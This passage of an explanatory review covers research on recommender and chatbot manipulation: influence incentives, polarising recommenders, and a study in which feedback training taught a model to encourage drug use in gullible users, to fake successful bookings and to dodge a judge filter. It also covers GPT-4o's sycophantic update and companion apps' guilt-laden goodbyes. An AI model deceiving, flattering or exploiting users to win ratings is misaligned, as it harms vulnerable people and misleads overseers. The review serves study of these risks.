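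Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited number of steps, when the system follows the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the user, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the user. In words, if an influenced user is worth more per step in the long run than the original user could ever be, a system with a long enough horizon does best by influencing.

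The proof relies on the system having to change the user only once. Getting the user to θ′ may take many steps and lose a lot of reward, but that loss is fixed, while the advantage afterwards grows with every step. Over enough steps, the loss barely affects the average reward. The theorem does not apply to Bob because he can go back. If he could not, the long-run averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply.

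Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly than *Agent Incentives* does. They compare how the user develops under the system with how the user would develop if the system did nothing, and they say there is an incentive if the two differ under every optimal policy. This definition includes side effects, which are changes in people that an optimal policy causes but that contribute nothing to the reward.

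The theorem is easy to overrate. It assumes that the influenced user is worth more, which is the argument's fourth premise and needs evidence about real people. "Long enough" may also be longer than any company trains for. The result describes the best possible policy, which a training run may never reach.

### Clickbait and short horizons

It may seem that engineers should keep horizons short, because a system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone and could not influence users in ways that take several steps.

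Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A user who trusts a feed is more likely to click on a sensational headline than on ordinary news. The article then disappoints, the user loses faith in the recommendations, and later rewards fall. A system with a horizon of one step ignores the later loss, so it chooses clickbait whenever the user still trusts the feed. With a longer horizon, it takes the loss into account and chooses ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

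In this example the system gains despite the change in its user. Losing trust makes the user less valuable, and the harm comes from optimising without regard to that loss. In Bob's case, the system gains from the change itself. An engineer who lengthens the time horizon to remove clickbait may therefore enable something like Bob's case, such as a sequence of videos that gradually builds a compulsive habit.

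Sometimes influence earns more than doing nothing only over a middle range of horizons. In another of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points in total and doing nothing earns 5. Influence is ahead over horizons of six to fifteen steps, then falls behind again at sixteen. An engineer who did not know these figures could not tell whether a longer or a shorter horizon was safer.

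### When training reveals a hidden incentive

Most of this reasoning concerns the best policy a system could have, while the fifth premise concerns what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues distinguish several stages between the two. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to the system if, given enough capacity and training, the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. A feed that would score better without its hardest-to-predict users has an incentive to drive them away, but if each training update covers only the current click, that incentive is not revealed to the system.

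The researchers built small "unit tests" to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden. In one, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point now but takes a full point off the next step's reward. They trained the program on its current reward alone, so it should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

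The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. It trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had cooperated at the previous step had higher scores at selection time, so they were kept and copied. In large populations the programs often ended up cooperating, although nobody had changed the reward, because selection restored the long-term incentive that the short horizon was supposed to hide.

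Cooperation sometimes persisted without selection among competing copies of a program. In some runs of Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates the value of each action from experience, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time even though it was set to maximize only its immediate reward. Its previous action tended to match its current one, so its value estimate for cooperating included rewards produced by earlier cooperation.

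The researchers next simulated a news service with several types of user, each with its own chance of clicking on each type of article. They programmed the simulation so that seeing a topic at the top of the page always made that type of user more interested in it, and users came back more often if the top article interested them and less often if it didn't. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In 20 trials, the researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which used 20 copies of the recommender and a round of selection every ten steps.

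Selection made the predictions improve faster and become more accurate. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the user base had typically collapsed to a single type. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection caused extra change only when accuracy was above about 60%. Below that, it caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly strong recommenders seem to have benefited from the incentive.

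Krueger and colleagues stress that users change in this simulation "by construction", so the experiment doesn't measure how malleable real readers are. It does show that a routine change in training method can increase a system's effect on its users while the reward stays the same. Inspecting the reward is therefore not enough to tell whether a system will influence people.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later used the same simulation to train recommenders with an objective designed to remove the incentive to change users. Users' preferences changed less than before, but they still drifted, because an accurate recommender shows people the topics they like and seeing a topic increases their interest in it. A change in users' preferences therefore does not by itself show that a feed has learned to change them.

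### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender changing a person's opinions as part of a policy to increase later engagement. They say an algorithm exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

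In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point for each click. There are five users, with these initial chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
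| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while the centrist's chances never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

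A rough calculation shows how annoying people can bring in more clicks under this rule. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts, each with a 40% chance of a click, would bring in 12 clicks on average. Now suppose that each right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by a tenth of its current value (a figure chosen here for illustration). Seven right-wing posts would bring in less than one click in total, but they would raise that chance to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of roughly 18.

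The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, this time with a long horizon, and tested it on each user 10,000 times. For about the first quarter of a session with left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three phases on users who had not appeared in training.

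Nothing the recommender showed the centrist could change that user's tastes, and there it followed the user's existing preferences. This suggests that it showed the other users opposing posts because of the effect those posts had, not because it generally tended to provoke users.

The polarising policy had little advantage over a much cruder one. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a recommender that chose its first ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had the best record so far, and it earned similar rewards. They see this as a sign of danger, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising policy even though a less harmful one did about as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the crude recommender's ten random posts included three or four from the opposing side on average, which also polarised people by accident. But the result also suggests that a company might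 be able to give up this kind of influence without losing much engagement, at least in a world like the simulated one.

### From incentive to behaviour

These results may not apply to real feeds. The researchers wrote the users' weakness into the simulations and made it easy for the recommender to find. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep-learning version that companies mostly use might have settled on a harmless one. Their recommender chose among three sources and planned over 30 steps. A real one chooses among a vast number of items for people who also talk to friends, change jobs and close the app. To learn that a video shown in March leads to more viewing in June, it would have to detect a faint signal in a lot of noise.

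The sceptic is right that simulations of this kind cannot show whether real users are as easy to influence as simulated ones. The simulations are better evidence about learning, because they show that standard training methods can find a strategy of changing users when one exists and the data reveal it, even if the strategy gives up clicks early to gain more later. The argument is therefore weakest on whether real systems get a clear enough signal to learn such a strategy.

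Evidence from real services is suggestive at best. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point to the spread of clickbait and angry posts, which platforms had to deliberately push down the rankings. Recommenders may have learned to favour sensational or infuriating posts because people click on them, or publishers may have noticed what gets clicks and produced more of it. Either way, this is influence over a single step, and a feed can profit from people's existing taste for outrage without making them angrier. The spread of these posts supports the claim that recommenders pick up on human weaknesses, but it is not evidence that they cultivate those weaknesses.

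Longer horizons would bring real systems closer to Bob's case, and companies have been moving in that direction. Carroll and colleagues reported that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering more powerful reinforcement learning aimed at long-term measures. Their 2024 paper cites 2023 work that used reinforcement learning to increase user retention on a very large short-video service. Unlike a system trained on single clicks, a system rewarded when people return days later can get more reward by influencing what they will want by then.

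A company can produce a similar effect without reinforcement learning. Suppose its engineers train each version of a feed on immediate clicks, then keep whichever version has the best revenue after three months. If one version makes people more dependent on the service, it will tend to win, much as the cooperating programs did in the unit tests. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such repeated retraining and tuning could push systems towards long-term manipulation. The same pressure could act on chatbots that learn from users' ratings, since a chatbot can raise its reward either by improving its answers or by changing how people rate them.

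The definition from Kasirzadeh and Evans suggests a more direct test. A company could train one version of its recommender normally and another on data that breaks the link between past recommendations and present tastes, then see where their recommendations differ. Randomly varying what some users see would help the company estimate that link. Outside researchers can rarely run this test because they lack the models and data. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, Twitter had published parts of its recommendation code but not the trained weights, the internal numbers that an auditor would need most. The companies that could run the test have little reason to publish the results, since evidence that their feeds manipulate users would damage them.

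## How systems trained to please users come to exploit vulnerable ones

Chatbots that learn from users' ratings are easier for outside researchers to test than feeds are, because some companies publish language models that anyone can download and train further. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The model learned to encourage gambling, theft and drug use in users who rewarded it for doing so. In one version of the experiment, it did this to 2% of users and treated the rest well. This was the first clear demonstration that a language model can learn to pick out vulnerable users without being told to.

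### Training on simulated ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, each with an invented user and a request. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a fresh batch of users, giving each of them one or two replies.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
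3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up examples, and the sixteenth with the lowest ratings count as thumbs-down examples.
4. The training procedure makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely.

The rating in the second step is an average over the scores the simulated user might give:

r = Σ k · p(k), summed over k = 1, …, 10

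Here p(k) is the probability that the simulated user gives the score k. If it gives an 8 with probability 70% and a 9 with probability 30%, the reply earns 8.3. The researchers used only the extremes because language models were bad at simulating users who only occasionally click thumbs up or thumbs down. For the fourth step they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. Most training on human preferences needs a comparison of two replies to the same message, which companies don't usually get from their users.

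### What the chatbot learned in four settings

In the therapy-talk scenario, the user described a temptation, such as drinking, violence or overspending, and gave a high rating to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to stop mentioning the consequences and to encourage the user. One invented user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was considering selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

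In the booking scenario, the user asks the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking software always returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to give low ratings when the chatbot tells them about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of booking, or to keep asking for details as if there had been no error.

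**Advice on actions.** The user is unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online gambling. In the simulation, users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This setting is closest to Bob and the conspiracy theories, because the chatbot can get higher ratings by changing what the user does.

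Before this training, the chatbot already often agreed with users whose questions revealed their political views. Afterwards it agreed more, even with the most extreme views.

The original model had behaved well except in some replies in the advice setting. The training method learns only from replies the chatbot happens to produce and has no special means of searching for new strategies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model.

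### How it singled out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues call users gameable if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. In the first experiments, every user was gameable. This was least realistic in therapy conversations, since many people would thank a chatbot for telling them a hard truth. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others who gave sensible feedback, and lowered the gameable share to 2%. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user before replying. One gameable user's profile described a man who tends to follow suggestions without questioning them, while the other profiles described more independent people.

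Some invented numbers show why training favours treating the two groups differently. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. The average change in rating is then:

- encouraging everyone: 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.82
- encouraging gameable users only: 0.02 × 4 = +0.08

The chatbot can gain only if it can tell the groups apart. Even an average gain of 0.08 can matter, because this training loop uses only the extremes. If the gameable users' conversations were all in the top sixteenth, they would make up about a third of the thumbs-up examples.

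In the experiment, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this even without a description of anyone as gullible. In one variation, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit users who liked red. In another, there were no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to identify gameable users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. A chatbot that can't reliably identify vulnerable users can therefore also harm people outside the group it gains from.

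Average scores hide this behaviour. If 2% of users were gameable and a chatbot gave harmful replies to all of them and nobody else, 98% of its conversations would still look fine. Standard tests may also miss the harmful replies, because they contain nothing that triggers them. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one of toxic language, which use quiz questions, requests for feedback on work such as poems, and unfinished sentences. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

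The researchers also had a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one case, it planned to tell a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose, and gave as one reason that agreeing with him would "keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like evidence of intent, but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as proof, because they had used an extreme prompt that pressed the model to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its reply.

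### Two safeguards that fell short

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company that relied on those tests might have believed the problem was under control.

The second safeguard used the language model GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

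Filtering fell short for two reasons. In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline replies that got through. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtler steering. Filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive, but this didn't seem to help much. This behaviour is also harder for users to discover, because a traveller who gives up on the trip may never learn that the booking software failed, whereas one with a false booking will eventually find out.

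### From simulated users to real ones

Language models played the users in the experiment, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The researchers acknowledge that real booking software doesn't always fail and that risky actions don't reliably lead to good experiences. The rates of harm in the simulation therefore can't serve as estimates for any real service.

The results are mainly evidence of what training can do when some users reward harmful replies. At least a few real users probably do, and the 2% result means that such users need not be typical for training to produce harmful behaviour. People may like having their views confirmed, rate a reply before its bad effects show, or fail to notice what the chatbot did, as with the hidden booking error. A 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on human evaluators'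 ratings can lead models to mislead those evaluators on factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

It is less certain that a real service would give the chatbot a clear enough signal. In the simulation, every conversation received a rating, and the gameable users all rewarded the same kind of reply. Real users rate few conversations and do so for many reasons, and a company combines their ratings with other rewards. OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows what can happen under those conditions.

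### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

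The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including changes to memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on such ratings. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

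User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. Their approval was a poor check on the training, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in such a comparison.

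OpenAI's account supports the view that training on ratings contributed to the flattery, but it doesn't show how much. The company doesn't describe retraining the model with only the new reward removed. The episode also differs from the simulation because the flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days. If the model had flattered only a small group of dependent users, the company's monitoring might have missed it.

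OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A thread on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company as admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user tests look good, and planned an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases.

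### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their owners gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps, and two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

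The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave each participant either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and the participant could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

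| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say (fear of missing out) | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (restraint) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
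| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user (guilt) | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Another 3.2% ignored the goodbye, a tactic that the experiments left out.)

All five replies to a goodbye kept people longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement after the goodbye rose by as much as 14 times. The increase is that large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing. The most effective reply gained about three messages and 82 seconds.

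Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger led people to write more, often just to object, but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the conversations that continued, users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. The replies are fairly clearly manipulative by the combined standard from the discussion of definitions, because they led people to act against a decision they had just announced.

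The guilt-inducing plea worked least well and, along with the grabbed arm, put people off the app most. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest, and they were no more likely to want to quit than after a neutral reply. A company that watched both engagement and complaints would therefore have little reason to remove it. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to depend on a close relationship.

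Guilt may work better on people who have known their AI companion for months. An earlier study by De Freitas, cited by Harvard Gazette, found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports that De Freitas has since argued that existing psychological research on attachment can explain such bonds. Participants who had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier had no such bond, so the experiment could understate the effect of guilt on regular users.

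### What flattery and friendliness do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers designed one version to flatter users, approving of their actions about as readily as leading commercial models do, and another version not to. After eight rounds of chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other version, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

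Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants who imagined themselves in a dispute, found larger effects of the same kind. Participants' judgements did not differ significantly when the tone was machine-like instead of warm, or when they were told that the advice came from an AI instead of a person, so labelling the advice as AI-generated would probably not help.

These experiments compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the second making people doubt themselves. They also measured what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologised. Still, the flattery they tested is common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

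In the 2025 preprint, which covered two of the three experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward the flattering version, which left people less willing to make up after a conflict.

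A single conversation can't show whether the preference lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship by joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

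In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People reported increasing sadness when conversations ended, and the increase was somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. It came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end of the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. They did not find the chatbot more helpful, and it had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

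Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. When the conversations are also about emotional topics, they expect one more for every 11. The effects peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the most intense version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway between the default Llama model and that peak.

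This is the best evidence so far that ratings collected after one conversation exaggerate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later. It supports OpenAI's conclusion that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. It is weaker evidence of harm, since most participants showed no sign of dependency and their health did not suffer. The participants were ordinary adults in a closely monitored study, so the results provide little evidence about people in crisis, including those whose deaths have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies.

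### Training, design and demand

A chatbot may flatter or cling because training on feedback taught it to, because its designers wanted it to, or because users seek out chatbots that do. Only the simulation by Williams and colleagues isolates the effect of training, because they compared the same model before and after training and nobody had told it to exploit anyone. With GPT-4o, all three causes may have played a part. Test users liked the flattering model, its training included a new reward based on users' approval, and managers released it despite their testers' doubts.

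For companion apps, an outsider can't tell whether the pleas come from training or from instructions that developers wrote, and De Freitas and colleagues don't settle the question. Their data fit poorly with the idea that the apps have come to use whichever tactics keep people longest. The two most common tactics, complaining that the user is leaving too soon and pleading, were the least effective in the experiment. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, yet Williams and colleagues name it as one of the few companies publicly known to train its chatbots for engagement. Neither point is decisive, because pleading may work better on long-term users and other companies may train for engagement without saying so.

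Some of the replies could be imitations of fiction, since a companion that grabs the user's arm is behaving like a character in a romance or a role-playing game. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and the researchers picked from the popular ones, so some of the clinging may have come from what users wrote and other users chose. Whatever the cause, a company can apparently prevent this behavior, since Flourish showed none of it.

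User demand explains flattery better than it explains manipulative goodbyes. People rate agreement highly and say they would come back for more, but the participants who stayed after a manipulative goodbye did not stay for enjoyment. Demand can also grow with use. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month of daily conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship, while a single conversation had no significant effect a month later. When a company defends its chatbot's warmth by saying that users prefer it, the chatbot may have helped create that preference.

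## Whether personal data makes manipulation at scale possible

A chatbot or feed can influence a user with little data about them, but Zuboff and other critics of surveillance-based business models argue that detailed records of individuals let companies manipulate people on a scale that ordinary advertisers cannot match. Some sellers have boasted of this ability. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the head of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica advertised its success at swaying voters by exploiting psychological weaknesses inferred from their online behaviour.

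For the critics to be right, five things have to be true:

1. Personal data reveal individual vulnerabilities.
2. Messages tailored to those vulnerabilities influence people more than general messages do.
3. The extra influence earns more than it costs.
4. People cannot notice the influence or avoid it.
5. Small effects on individuals add up to something serious across a population.

### What the data reveal

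Software can infer a good deal about a person's character from trivial records. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites research in which an algorithm with 300 of a person's Facebook Likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. Advertising companies have far more data than Likes. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's system represents each user as a list of 72 numbers, which capture most of what the company knows about that person that is relevant to choosing advertisements.

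An advertiser who knows that a woman is shy still knows little about how to get her to buy something she will regret. Kopp (2026), in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, thinks this distinction between a trait and a vulnerability matters less than it seems, because advertising systems learn which people respond to which approach. She argues that this amounts to measuring susceptibility, whatever the company calls it. She adds that systems increasingly make these inferences in real time and then discard them, which leaves no stored profile for privacy law to govern.

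Kopp works for an advocacy group, the Center for Digital Democracy, and reasons from how the products work, without measuring how often they single out weaknesses. The simulation by Williams and colleagues shows that a system can do this. Their chatbot learned to exploit whichever users rewarded it, even when a favourite colour was the only clue to which users those were. Personal data very probably help a system predict who will respond to what, and in some cases pick out weaknesses, but nobody outside the companies knows how often.

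### Matching advertisements to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of tailoring. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Likes instead. They used a database of users who had taken a personality test to find Likes typical of each trait. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

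They then ran three real campaigns. The first promoted beauty products to women. Some of its advertisements were written for extraverts and others for introverts, and both groups saw both kinds. The second did the same for a crossword app, with people high and low in openness (a taste for novelty). The third promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience and compared the company's usual slogan with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day.

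| Campaign | People reached | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, matched ad | Same, comparison ad | Advertising cost per sale or install, matched and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 (mismatched) | £8.06 and £12.66 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 661 | 507 (mismatched) | $1.79 and $1.95 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 374 | 324 (usual slogan) | $2.91 and $3.21 |

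The paper's headline figure of up to 50% more purchases comes from the beauty campaign. It is based on 390 sales in total, and matching made no difference to clicks there. In the crossword campaign, the matched advertisement clearly helped only among people low in openness.

In 2018 Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not shown the advertisements at random. Its software shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same group can therefore reach different kinds of people within it, so a difference in sales may come from the audience rather than the wording.

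Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, have since measured how common this is. They examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two campaigns. In 22% of their comparisons of user characteristics, the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). They also examined 3,204 "Lift" tests, in which the system picks an advertisement for each user as usual, then withholds it from a randomly chosen group. Only 0.16% of comparisons in these tests showed a gap that large.

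In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery software can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought it very unlikely to explain their own pattern of results. The Meta data come from 2025, so they cannot settle what happened in 2017. But delivery was certainly uneven in the crossword campaign, where the advertisement written for open people reached 29,277 of them and only 8,926 of the others. The experiments show that matched campaigns sold more, but not how much of the gain came from persuasion.

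### Personalised arguments from chatbots

Tailoring a message used to require a person to write every version. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's language models to write the versions from one-line prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is reserved and quiet". Across seven small experiments with a total of 1,788 people, extraverts and people high in openness mostly gave higher ratings to advertisements written for people like them, but agreeable people showed no such preference.

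Matching advertisements to personality had a less reliable effect on what people would pay. When participants saw several advertisements, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered about $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted advertisement. In a stricter experiment, where 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement, they still rated a matching one as more effective, but matching did not significantly change what they would pay.

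*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured changes of opinion instead of ratings, and found no benefit from personalization. GPT-4 wrote short political messages using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age and party. These messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average, while a generic message moved it by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving the model more facts made no clear difference.

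Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied that demographic facts are much cruder than psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that campaigns actually have and use demographic facts, and that their own experiment had measured attitude change directly. The second point is stronger. The ratings are weak evidence of influence, because people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without being persuaded by it. But an experiment with demographic facts can't rule out that psychological traits would work better.

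Part of the conflict may also come from the choice of baseline. In Hackenburg and Margetts, messages tailored to the wrong facts moved opinion by 3.12 points, about half as much as the generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found something similar with appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently did worst, while correctly tailored ones beat generic ones in one of the two studies. The beauty and crossword campaigns had no generic advertisement, so some of the apparent benefit of matching may come from mismatched advertisements doing worse than a generic one would have.

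Conversation gives a model more chances to use personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of moving the participant towards its side were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without them. When GPT-4 didn't have them, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters were no more persuasive with the facts than without them.

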